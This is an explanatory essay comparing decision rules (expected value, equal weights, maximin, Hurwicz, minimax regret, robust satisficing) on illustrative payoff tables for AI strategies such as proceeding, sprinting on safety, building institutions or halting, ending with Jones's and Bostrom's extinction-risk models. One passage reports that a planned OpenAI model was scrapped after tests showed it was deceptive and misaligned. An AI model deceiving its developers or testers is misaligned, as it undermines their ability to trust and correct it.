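# Expected value and its rivals in AI strategy: maximin, minimax regret, robust satisficing and info-gap

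## Choosing a strategy when the probabilities are disputed

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules for doing this, and the rules often lead to different choices. The difference matters in planning for advanced AI, because specialists disagree about when very capable AI will arrive and how hard it will be to make it do what its developers intend.

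Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend on reducing the dangers of AI. It could fund research on alignment, the problem of making very capable AI reliably pursue what its developers intend, or campaigns and policy work that aim to slow AI development. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debate this division in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* and note that substantial money already goes to both sides. The foundation's options also differ in how soon they would help. Advice to current ministers produces results within months, a new doctoral programme perhaps after eight years. The board has to vote even though one adviser says AI will probably overtake the best human experts within a year or two and another says 2050 is a better guess.

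The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives civil servants five scenarios for 2030, ranging from a slowdown in AI progress to a take-off in which misaligned systems pose severe risks. The office wants departments to test their policies against these scenarios, and it deliberately does not estimate how likely any of them is.

### Strategies, states, payoffs and credences

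In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski set out the few terms decision theorists use to describe such problems. A strategy, or act, is one of the options the planner can choose. A state, or scenario, is one way the world might turn out, and the planner does not control which state is the true one. A payoff is a number for how good the result of a strategy is in a given state. The decision can then be written as a table, with strategies in rows, states in columns and a payoff in each cell.

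A credence is a person's degree of belief in a state, stated as a probability. A planner who has credences can write one at the head of each column, and together they must sum to 1. For the foundation the table might look like this, with letters where the board would have to supply numbers:

| | Short timelines, easy alignment | Short timelines, hard alignment | Long timelines, easy alignment | Long timelines, hard alignment |
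|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Credence** | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
| **Fund alignment research** | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
| **Fund a slowdown** | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
| **Split the money** | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 |

Laying the problem out this way helps show what people disagree about. Two board members may accept every payoff in the table and differ only about the credences. Or they may share the credences and differ about b2, the good that a slowdown campaign would do if AI is coming soon and is hard to align. More forecasting could help with the first disagreement but would do little for the second, which depends on how well campaigns work.

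The timelines in the column headings measure the time until AI matches top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. They are *short* if this happens before 2030 and *long* if it happens later or never. Alignment is *easy* if careful use of methods close to those developers already have is enough to make AI of that level reliably pursue what its developers intend. It is *hard* if those methods fall short and success needs something that nobody has yet worked out. These definitions of difficulty don't depend on the time available, so time pressure affects the payoffs instead. If alignment is hard, researchers have years to find the missing methods under long timelines but not under short ones.

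Both pairs are simplifications. Timelines and alignment difficulty each vary continuously, and a planner could divide either into ten columns instead of two, but four columns are enough for the rules to lead to different choices.

The phrase "does not control" can also mislead, because a slowdown campaign is meant to change when AI arrives. If "short" meant that AI does arrive before 2030, the campaign would look like a waste of money. The arrival date within each column would be the same whatever the foundation did, so the only visible difference would be its spending. The table would hide the campaign's intended benefit, which is to move the world from the short column to the long one. The remedy is to define each state by what would happen if the planner did not intervene, and to include in the payoffs what the intervention changes. The Government Office for Science's scenarios similarly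 leave out any policy intervention by the UK government, so that departments can use them to test interventions.

### Why neither question is settled

Forecasts of AI timelines differ by decades, and the gap did not close in 2026. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave a 35% to 65% chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Their forecast changed most because of an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Later that month, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed whether AI research will accelerate itself enough to produce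 AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

A broader panel expects a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning, roughly, AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that such agreement comes before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying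 the 80% by the 25% suggests a chance of about 20% by 2039 and a smaller one by 2030, though combining medians this way is crude. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The three sets of numbers measure slightly different events, and the panel answered in April and May, months before METR's estimate. Slow forecasts may also deserve less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had done better but still expected it to be too slow. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. An AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.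 But Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so we can't directly infer when AI will match experts at nearly everything from how much forecasters underestimated it at mathematics.

Opinions on how hard alignment is may vary even more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, debated Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, in August 2026 (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky argued that present human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align superhuman AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell appears closer to Yudkowsky on this point, judging by The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The article also reports that OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive and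 otherwise misaligned.

It is unclear how much evidence today's models provide here. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (writing as evhub, 2025) judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones. In their conversation with Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how much the apparent niceness of present AIs indicates about the way far more powerful ones will treat people. The scrapped OpenAI model can support either optimism, because tests caught the problem before release, or pessimism, because current training methods produced it.

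### What nearly everyone agrees on

Some choices can be made without probabilities. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Suppose the foundation can make the same grant with or without a clause that lets it redirect unspent money, and the clause costs nothing and does not deter the grantee. The grant with the clause does better in states where the original plan turns out badly, and equally well in states where it turns out well. The grant without the clause is therefore dominated, and the board can reject it without settling anything about timelines.

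Dominitz and Manski report a near consensus that planners should eliminate dominated strategies if identifying them requires no resources. A planner who switches from a dominated strategy to the better one loses nothing, whatever the true state, and may gain, so people who are sure of short timelines and people who are sure of long ones can both endorse the switch.

The principle depends on having the right columns. A board that treats short timelines as certain will delete the two long-timeline columns, and the doctoral programme may then look dominated because its first graduates would arrive too late to matter. If the board restores those columns, the programme may be the best row in one of them. Dominitz and Manski warn more generally that a planner who lists too few states will wrongly discard some strategies, and one who lists too many will wrongly keep some. They call a strong belief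 without a credible foundation "incredible certitude", and someone who disregards credible information a "nihilist". They leave open how to find the realistic list between these extremes, and decision theory itself does not answer that question.

Dominance also rules out few strategies. A strategy that does better than every alternative in even one state cannot be dominated, however badly it does in the others. Emergency spending is plausibly the best use of money if AI is coming soon and is hard to align, and institution-building is plausibly the best use if AI is coming late, so neither is dominated. Dominance tends to rule out poorly designed versions of a strategy, such as the grant without the clause, but it leaves the broad directions that the board is arguing about.

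### Why the rest is contested

Any two remaining strategies with different payoffs must each beat the other in at least one state, since otherwise one would be dominated. To choose between them, the planner has to decide how much a gain in one state counts against a loss in another, and the payoffs don't settle that. In his 1967 textbook on statistical decisions, which Dominitz and Manski quote, Thomas Ferguson dismissed the cases that avoid this problem: "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting."

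Each rule for choosing is a way of setting that exchange rate. Maximizing expected value sets it with credences. A strategy's expected value is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by the probability of its state. Other rules don't use credences. They compare strategies by the worst payoff in each row, or by how far each strategy falls short of the best available in each column. Dominitz and Manski hold that decision theory does not rank these rules by intelligence, and that a planner who follows any of them behaves reasonably. Many defenders of expected value would disagree, because they think a rational planner has credences and should act on them, and that a planner who refuses to state any will reveal some by choosing.

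The dispute would be smaller if planners faced only *risk*, a situation in which the probabilities are known. The owner of a roulette wheel knows the odds on each spin, and nobody disputes them. Over thousands of spins, the owner's earnings per spin will be close to the average payoff those odds predict, so it is natural to maximize that average. The foundation has no such odds and will not get to repeat its decision thousands of times.

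*Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that links choices to results. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the research organisation RAND, adds disagreement about how to value the outcomes, and *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* adds disagreement about the boundaries of the system under study. Other definitions are stricter. In *Tough enough?* (2020), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad cite an encyclopedia of operations research that defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which planners can list several plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood. The Government Office for Science defines it as a situation in which even the range of possibilities is unknown and collecting more data cannot resolve the uncertainty.

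AI timelines meet some of these definitions and not others. Erdil and Kokotajlo cannot agree on a probability, which satisfies RAND's definition, but each has a probability and can rank the possibilities, so neither meets the encyclopedia's condition. The claim that data make no difference also seems wrong, since Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply in under three months, mostly because of one new estimate. Deep uncertainty fits the foundation's case only in the sense of disagreement, because its advisers have credences that conflict. Whether the board should merge them into credences of its own, and how much trust the result would deserve, is a separate dispute.

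### A short history of the rules

Weighting results by their probabilities goes back to the 1700s, while the main rules that do without probabilities date from the mid-twentieth century. The statistician Abraham Wald, in work that culminated in a 1950 book, studied *maximin*, which picks the strategy whose worst payoff is highest. Leonard Savage reviewed the book in 1951 and objected to the pessimism of considering only worst cases. He suggested what became *minimax regret*, which picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between a strategy's payoff in a state and the best payoff available in that state. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise, the *Hurwicz rule*, which scores a strategy by a weighted mix of its best and worst payoffs. In 1957 R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa surveyed these rules as ways of deciding under what they called complete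 ignorance.

Herbert Simon doubted that people and organisations could find the best option, and in 1956 he called looking for one that is good enough *satisficing*. Operations researchers later applied that idea to decisions with many possible futures. *Robust satisficing* picks the strategy that is good enough in the widest range of states or probability assignments. Around 2000, RAND developed *Robust Decision Making*, which tests strategies against many simulated futures to find where each fails. Yakov Ben-Haim's *info-gap theory* ranks plans by how wrong an estimate can be before the plan misses its requirement.

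The newer methods focus largely on building the decision table, which the older rules take as given. RAND's Robert Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that Robust Decision Making reduces a complex problem to a few trade-offs for people to weigh, rather than determining the best strategy. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that description only partly. They point out that such a tool has to assume something about what makes a decision good before anyone can use it to identify the information that matters.

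## One AI strategy choice under each rule

The foundation could only fund other people's work. A government that can speed up or stop frontier development (the building of the most capable AI systems) has more options. It could let developers *proceed* at full pace. It could *sprint* on near-term safety, putting money and staff into alignment, testing and security work that might produce results within two or three years. It could *build* the research field and the institutions that oversee AI, which takes longer. Or it could *halt* frontier development.

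| | Short, easy | Short, hard | Long, easy | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proceed** | 100 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| **Sprint** | 90 | 30 | 70 | 45 |
| **Build** | 85 | 5 | 95 | 80 |
| **Halt** | 40 | 45 | 40 | 50 |

The payoffs run from 0 (worst) to 100 (best) and are illustrative, not estimates. They reflect rough assumptions about each option. Proceeding brings the benefits soonest if alignment is easy and ends very badly if it is hard. Sprinting helps somewhat in every state, but work aimed at the next two years loses value if AI takes twenty. Building does very well under long timelines, even if alignment is hard, but if AI is coming soon and alignment is hard, the new researchers and institutions arrive too late. Halting gives up most of the benefits in every state and prevents most of the harm. As in the foundation's table, the effects of a halt are included in its payoffs, not in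 the columns.

None of the four options is dominated. Sprint is the only one that isn't the best choice in any column, but it beats Proceed in both hard columns, Build in both short ones and Halt in both easy ones.

In the formulas below, x is a strategy, s is a state and u(x, s) is the payoff of x in s.

### Expected value

EV(x) = Σ P(s) · u(x, s), summed over all states

Each row's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the credence in its column. The best choice under this rule is the row with the highest expected value.

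One planner has a credence of 0.6 in short timelines and 0.1 in hard alignment, and treats the two questions as independent. Multiplying gives credences of 0.54, 0.06, 0.36 and 0.04 for the four columns. The expected value of Proceed is 0.54 × 100 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.36 × 90 + 0.04 × 10 = 86.8. The next table gives the expected value of every strategy for this planner and three others, with the highest score in bold.

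| Credence in short | Credence in hard | Proceed | Sprint | Build | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | **86.8** | 77.4 | 83.6 | 40.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 68.4 | 68.2 | **72.8** | 42.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 40.4 | **54.2** | 46.8 | 43.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 43.6 | 33.4 | **44.8** |

So four planners can accept every payoff, follow the same rule and still choose four different strategies.

The switch from Proceed to Build between the top two rows reflects a tradeoff between doing well if alignment is easy and doing well if it is hard. With 60% credence in short timelines, Proceed averages 96 if alignment is easy and 4 if it is hard, while Build averages 89 and 35. Proceed's 7-point gain in the easy case exactly offsets its 31-point loss in the hard case when the credence in hard alignment is 7/38, or about 18%. Build leads from there to about 80%, Halt leads above that, and Sprint never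 leads. With 80% credence in short timelines, Sprint replaces Build in the middle range. Proceed leads until the credence in hard alignment reaches about 28%, Sprint leads from there to about 78%, and Halt leads above that.

If a planner's credence in short timelines is below 25%, Build has the highest expected value whatever their credence in hard alignment. This would apply to the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, whose answers imply a chance well under 25% that AI of roughly this kind arrives before 2030. The AI Futures Project's forecasters are above the threshold, so their choice would depend on their credence in hard alignment.

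The choice can depend on whether timelines and alignment difficulty are independent. Suppose alignment will be hard only if timelines are short, perhaps because the methods that would produce advanced AI quickly are also difficult to control. A planner with the same overall credences of 0.6 and 0.3 then assigns 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0 to the four columns. Proceed scores 66, Build 65 and Sprint 64, so the choice moves from Build to Proceed. It moves even though the planner is just as worried about alignment as before, because most of Build's advantage over Proceed is in the long-hard column, which now has no weight.

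### Equal weights

EW(x) = (1/n) · Σ u(x, s), where n is the number of states

A planner with no credences could average each row. Build scores (85 + 5 + 95 + 80)/4 = 66.25, ahead of Sprint at 58.75, Proceed at 50 and Halt at 43.75. Build has three payoffs of 80 or more, and its 5 in the short-hard column gets only a quarter of the weight.

This rule is often associated with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) points out that it is expected value with the assumption that every scenario is equally likely, so it uses probabilities even though it may not appear to. Here it gives the same answer as a credence of 0.5 on each question.

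The choice under equal weighting also depends on how finely the planner divides the future. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives a small example in which splitting one state into two identical ones reverses the choice. In the AI table, the reversal takes a split into three. If an analyst divides short-hard into three columns, one for each way the safety methods might fail, and copies the same payoffs into each, short-hard futures carry half the weight instead of a quarter. The split adds no new information, but Sprint takes the lead, with an average of 49.2 to Build's 45.8.

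Critics reject equal weighting for this reason, but Gustafsson thinks their objection would count against every plausible rule. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor 1951) had studied such rules by asking which basic conditions each one meets. Gustafsson uses the same approach to prove that no rule can ignore the splitting of states and also meet four other conditions, which include ranking a strategy above any that it dominates and not reversing two strategies' order when a third becomes available. On this view, every plausible rule needs some principle for deciding what counts as one state.

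### Maximin and the Hurwicz rule

Maximin: choose the x with the highest value of min u(x, s), the lowest payoff in its row

Maximin picks Halt because its worst payoff, 40, is higher than those of Sprint (30), Build (5) and Proceed (0). Proceed, Sprint and Build do worst in the short-hard column, while Halt does worst in the two easy columns, where stopping development wastes an opportunity. Only these worst payoffs affect the choice, so maximin would still pick Halt if Build scored 100 in its other three columns.

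Duplicate columns don't affect maximin, so the analyst's split doesn't change its ranking. But maximin fails another of Gustafsson's conditions. Suppose a badly run version of Halt scores 40 in the long-hard column instead of 50. Halt dominates this version, but maximin ranks the two equally because both have a worst payoff of 40. A planner should therefore delete dominated strategies before applying maximin.

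The Hurwicz rule brings the best payoff back in:

H(x) = a · max u(x, s) + (1 − a) · min u(x, s), where a is between 0 and 1

The planner chooses the weight a. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call it a coefficient of optimism. Some textbooks attach the letter to the worst payoff instead, so 0.2 in one book can mean 0.8 in another. With a on the best payoff, the scores are:

- Proceed: 100a
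- Sprint: 30 + 60a
- Build: 5 + 90a
- Halt: 40 + 10a

Halt and Sprint tie when 40 + 10a = 30 + 60a, which gives a = 0.2. Sprint and Proceed tie when 30 + 60a = 100a, which gives a = 0.75. Halt therefore ranks first when a is below 0.2, including at a = 0, where the rule is maximin. Sprint ranks first between 0.2 and 0.75, and Proceed ranks first above 0.75.

Build never comes first, because it beats Proceed only when a is below 0.5 and beats Sprint only when a is above about 0.83. This is strange for the strategy with the highest average payoff, but the rule uses only Build's worst and best payoffs, 5 and 95, and ignores its 80 and 85. Build's worst and best payoffs are both close to Proceed's, while Sprint's best payoff is slightly lower than Build's and its worst is much higher.

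Hurwicz knew that his rule ignored every payoff between the best and the worst. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he was less interested in his formula than in the whole class of rules that depend only on the best and worst cases, and he proved that some innocent-looking conditions lead to that class. The main ones are that it doesn't matter which state a payoff falls in, and that merging two states makes no difference if each strategy has the same payoff in both.

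Build illustrates the core of the proof. Its row is at least as good as a row of 5, 5, 5 and 95, and no better than a row of 5, 95, 95 and 95. Merging duplicate states turns each of those two rows into a choice with one state worth 5 and one worth 95, so they must be equally good. Build lies between them, so it must be equally good too. A planner who wants Build's 80 and 85 to count has to give up one of the conditions. A reader's comment under the essay draws the natural conclusion that, without probabilities, there is no principled way to weigh the middle cases.

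### Minimax regret

R(x, s) = max u(y, s) − u(x, s), where the maximum is over every available strategy y

Choose the x whose largest regret, max R(x, s), is smallest

The best payoffs in the four columns are 100, 45, 95 and 80, and each regret is the best payoff in its column minus the payoff in that cell.

| | Short, easy | Short, hard | Long, easy | Long, hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
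| **Proceed** | 0 | 45 | 5 | 70 | 70 |
| **Sprint** | 10 | 15 | 25 | 35 | **35** |
| **Build** | 15 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| **Halt** | 60 | 0 | 55 | 30 | 60 |

Sprint has the smallest maximum regret, so minimax regret picks it, even though no planner who knew the true state would. It is never far behind the best strategy for the state that occurs. Doss-Gollin passes on a similar warning from the literature on water systems that a design can score well on robustness tests without being the best design for any single scenario.

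Sprint's margin over Build is only 5 points, and it depends on the short-hard column, where Build's regret is 40 because Halt scores 45. If the government could not enforce a halt, the best payoff left in that column would be Sprint's 30. Build's largest regret would then fall to 25 while Sprint's stayed at 35, so the rule would pick Build. Raising Build's short-hard payoff from 5 to anything above 10 would also make the rule pick Build.

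Proceed's largest regret is 70, under long timelines with hard alignment, where it scores 10 and Build scores 80. Its worst payoff is 0, under short timelines with hard alignment, but its regret there is only 45 because the best available strategy scores 45.

Minimax regret and maximin, which people sometimes confuse, give the same choice only in special cases, according to Manski (2026) in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. One such case is when every column has the same best payoff, because regret is then a fixed number minus the payoff. Suppose instead that other countries' preparations would add 50 points to the short-hard column whatever strategy the government chose. The regrets would not change, so minimax regret would still pick Sprint. The expected values would all rise by the same amount, so their order would not change either. But the worst payoffs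 would become 10 for Proceed, 45 for Sprint, 55 for Build and 40 for Halt, so maximin would move from Halt to Build.

Minimax regret differs from expected value because it ranks strategies by their *largest* regret. If the planner instead averaged the regrets, using the same credences, the ranking would match that of expected value, since each strategy's average regret is the average of the best payoffs in each column minus the strategy's own expected payoff. With equal weights, the average regrets are 13.75 for Build, 21.25 for Sprint, 30 for Proceed and 36.25 for Halt.

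So far the government has had to pick one row. Manski also describes a planner who can give one treatment to part of a population and a rival treatment to the rest. When neither treatment is certain to be better, minimax regret divides the population between them, which limits the size of either possible mistake. The government could similarly split its effort between Sprint and Build. Putting two-thirds into Sprint and one-third into Build gives a regret of 23.3 in both hard columns and less in the easy ones, compared with a maximum of 35 for Sprint alone. This assumes that the value of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts, which may be too optimistic, because an institution built with a third of the effort might provide much less than a third of the benefit.

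### Counting the states that are good enough

N(x) = the number of states in which u(x, s) ≥ t

Here t is the lowest payoff the planner would accept, and the rule picks the strategy that reaches t in the most states. This is the simplest form of robust satisficing. McPhail, Maier and colleagues call it the domain criterion in *Robustness Metrics* (2018) and trace it to a 1963 proposal by Starr.

| Threshold | Proceed | Sprint | Build | Halt |
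|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | **4** | 3 | **4** |
| 40 | 2 | 3 | 3 | **4** |
| 60 | 2 | 2 | **3** | 0 |

At a threshold of 30, Sprint and Halt tie because both meet it in every state. At 40, Sprint fails in the short-hard column, and Halt is the only strategy that passes everywhere. Maximin must also choose Halt, because 40 is the highest threshold that any strategy can meet in every state. At 60, Halt fails in every state, while Build fails in only one.

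Between these values, the top-ranked strategy changes several times. Sprint and Build tie for first at thresholds above 40 and up to 45, Build ranks first alone above 45 and up to 80, and Proceed ranks first alone above 85 and up to 90. A planner can therefore arrive at any of the four strategies by raising the threshold, though Sprint only ties for first.

The count also doesn't measure how far a strategy falls short of the threshold. At a threshold of 60, payoffs of 59 and 0 are equally bad. That is reasonable if the threshold marks a real limit, as in McPhail and colleagues' example of a city whose water supply has to meet demand. It is harder to defend if 60 is just an arbitrary round number, and nothing in the AI table marks a point at which an outcome becomes acceptable.

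Counting also has the problem of weights. Each column counts once, so splitting a state gives it more influence, as it does with equal weighting. In Doss-Gollin's example, a dike meets its standard in 70% of simulated futures when the analyst samples sea-level rise evenly between 0 and 2 metres. The same dike meets the same standard in 90% of futures when the samples cluster between 0.3 and 0.7 metres.

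Info-gap theory is missing from these calculations because it starts from a single best estimate, which needs a different kind of example.

### Where the rules would agree

| Rule | Choice | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, 0.6 short and 0.1 hard | Proceed | High payoffs when alignment is easy |
| Expected value, 0.6 and 0.3 | Build | Much better than Proceed in long-hard |
| Expected value, 0.8 and 0.6 | Sprint | Beats Build in both short columns |
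| Expected value, 0.8 and 0.8 | Halt | Best payoff in short-hard, now the likeliest state |
| Equal weights | Build | Three payoffs of 80 or more |
| Maximin | Halt | Never pays less than 40 |
| Hurwicz, a below 0.2 | Halt | Highest floor |
| Hurwicz, a from 0.2 to 0.75 | Sprint | A fair floor with a best payoff of 90 |
| Hurwicz, a above 0.75 | Proceed | Highest best payoff |
| Minimax regret | Sprint | Never more than 35 behind the best |
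| Threshold of 30 | Sprint and Halt tie | Both pass in all four states |
| Threshold of 40 | Halt | The only one that passes in all four |
| Threshold of 60 | Build | Fails only in short-hard |

Every strategy ranks first under at least one rule. The same is true in an example from outside AI. Doss-Gollin applies six rules to a table of three dike heights and three levels of sea-level rise, and each height ranks first under at least one rule.

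The rules would agree, apart from ties such as the one between Halt and its badly run twin, if one strategy were at least as good as all the others in every state. They can disagree when one strategy is better in some states and worse in others, and how much they disagree depends on which states those are. McPhail and colleagues tested this on real and hypothetical water systems by checking how often two rules ranked a pair of plans in the same order. Minimax regret and a rule based only on the best payoff agreed on 92% of pairs for Adelaide's water supply, but on only 50% for flooding at Lake Como. The rules were the same in both places, so the difference came from the plans and the scenarios.

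Most of the disagreement between the rules in the AI table comes from the short-hard column. If the government deleted that column, it would choose Build under equal weights, maximin and minimax regret, and under the Hurwicz rule for any weight up to 0.93. Whether the government takes short-hard seriously can therefore matter more than which of these rules it uses.

Deleting a column is drastic when a planner might only half believe that it belongs in the table. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose giving each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1 and multiplying its payoffs by that number. Unlike credences, the degrees don't have to add up to 1, so a planner can lower one without raising the others. If short-hard has a degree below 0.875 and the other columns keep a full 1, Build's largest weighted regret drops below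 35 and minimax regret switches from Sprint to Build. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that the method works less well with maximin. If short-hard has a degree of 0, every payoff in its column becomes 0, so all four strategies tie with a worst payoff of 0 because of a state that the planner considers impossible.

The government could also try to improve Build's weak cell. Suppose it added an emergency plan that raised Build's short-hard payoff from 5 to 42 and left its other payoffs unchanged. Build would then rank first under equal weights, maximin and minimax regret, and under the Hurwicz rule for any weight up to about 0.89. It would also rank first or tie for first at all three thresholds. Of the four planners who maximize expected value, only the one with a credence of 0.1 in hard alignment would still prefer Proceed, which would have an expected value of 86.8 against 85.8 for Build.

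## The case for maximizing expected value

Every strategy in the AI table ranks first under some rule, so a planner needs a reason to choose one rule over another. Expected value has the most developed defence. Its supporters prove that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions, known as axioms, ranks options by an expected value, even if they never calculate one.

### What the axioms prove

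In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between gambles with known odds. Their theorem, in its usual modern form, needs four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the planner prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: a planner who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
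- Independence: a planner who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, if the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.

If a planner meets all four, we can give each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the planner always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The numbers come from the planner's choices. We set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 100. If the government thinks a halt under short timelines and easy alignment is exactly as good as a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst, that halt has a utility of 40. A more cautious government would demand better odds before gambling, so it would give the halt a higher utility. Payoffs measured this way already include the planner's attitude to risk.

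Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the odds as given, which is little help to someone planning for AI. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem starts from a table with no credences at all and looks only at which strategies the planner prefers to which. His central axiom is the *sure-thing principle*. In its simplest form, a board that would fund a project if it knew timelines were short, and would also fund it if it knew they were long, should fund it without knowing. More generally, a state in which two strategies pay the same should not affect the choice between them. Take two grants:

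| | Long timelines | Short, easy | Short, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grant A** | 50 | 90 | 20 |
| **Grant B** | 50 | 60 | 40 |

The choice should depend only on whether A's extra 30 points in the second column are worth more than B's extra 20 in the third, so changing both 50s to 10s should make no difference. But maximin picks B in the original table, where B's worst payoff is 40 and A's is 20, and ranks the grants equally after the change, because both then have a worst payoff of 10.

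Savage proved that a planner who meets this axiom and several others acts as if maximizing expected utility with one set of probabilities and one utility scale. The probabilities come from the planner's preferences between simple bets. Suppose the planner can choose between a prize if AI arrives before 2030 and the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. If they have no preference when 35 balls are red, their credence in arrival before 2030 is 0.35. Another of Savage's axioms ensures that the credence would be the same with a different prize.

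This is a serious challenge to anyone who refuses to state probabilities. They still have to choose, and their choices will either fit some set of probabilities or break an axiom. But the theorem doesn't show that the probabilities are any good, since someone who is certain that AI will never arrive can satisfy every axiom. It also doesn't show that breaking an axiom is always a mistake. Completeness is a lot to ask of a planner who has almost no evidence about how two strategies compare.

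The philosopher John Broome accepts much of this and still defends the rule. In *A Small Chance of Disaster* (2013), he says that the only sound way to justify expected utility is to defend its axioms one at a time. He grants that there are reasons to doubt the result but thinks the theory is nearer the truth than its rivals. In *Valuing Policies in Response to Climate Change* (2012), he argues that the axioms apply even where there are no objective probabilities. His advice on climate policy, which Mogensen and Thorstad quote, is to keep to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values."

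Broome also corrects the common misreading that maximizing expected value means planning for the most likely future. A house fire is unlikely, but it would be bad enough to justify buying a fire extinguisher. Likewise, the planner with a credence of 0.3 in hard alignment thinks easy alignment is much more likely, but still chooses Build because of what happens if alignment is hard.

### Growth against extinction

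The economist Charles Jones (2023) uses the expected value rule in *The A.I. Dilemma* to ask how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for much faster growth.

In his first model, society chooses how many years, T, to use a powerful AI. Consumption per person, c, grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and each year of use brings a probability δ of killing everyone. With the utility of being dead set at zero, society maximizes the chance of survival times the utility of being alive:

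Expected utility = e^(−δT) · u(c), where c = c₀ · e^(gT)

Using the AI for one more year is worth it as long as δ · v(c) is no more than g, where δ is the annual risk, g is the growth rate, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, standard estimates value a year of life at about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, which is deliberately generous, and carries a 1% annual risk, which he describes as made up. Society should then keep using the AI until v rises from 6 to 10.

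How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter γ. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility has a ceiling. Richer people then have less to gain from more goods and more to lose by dying, so v rises quickly.

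With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33% chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With γ at 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, accepting a 4% risk for a 57% rise. With γ at 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, accepting a 2% risk.

In Jones's second model, the decision is yes or no, with a single risk of extinction at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. In some columns AI also halves the death rate from other causes, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

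| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.01** | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1% is surprisingly low for a prize of infinite consumption because, when γ is 2, present American life already has a utility of 6 on Jones's scale and the ceiling is 7. Unlimited wealth therefore adds only a sixth, and ordinary growth of 2% a year would gradually provide part of that even without AI. Longer lives have no such ceiling in the model, and they offset the risk of extinction directly because both change people's chances of staying alive.

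### How long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats longer lives as the main benefit of superintelligence and considers only people who are alive now. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it succeeds and keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

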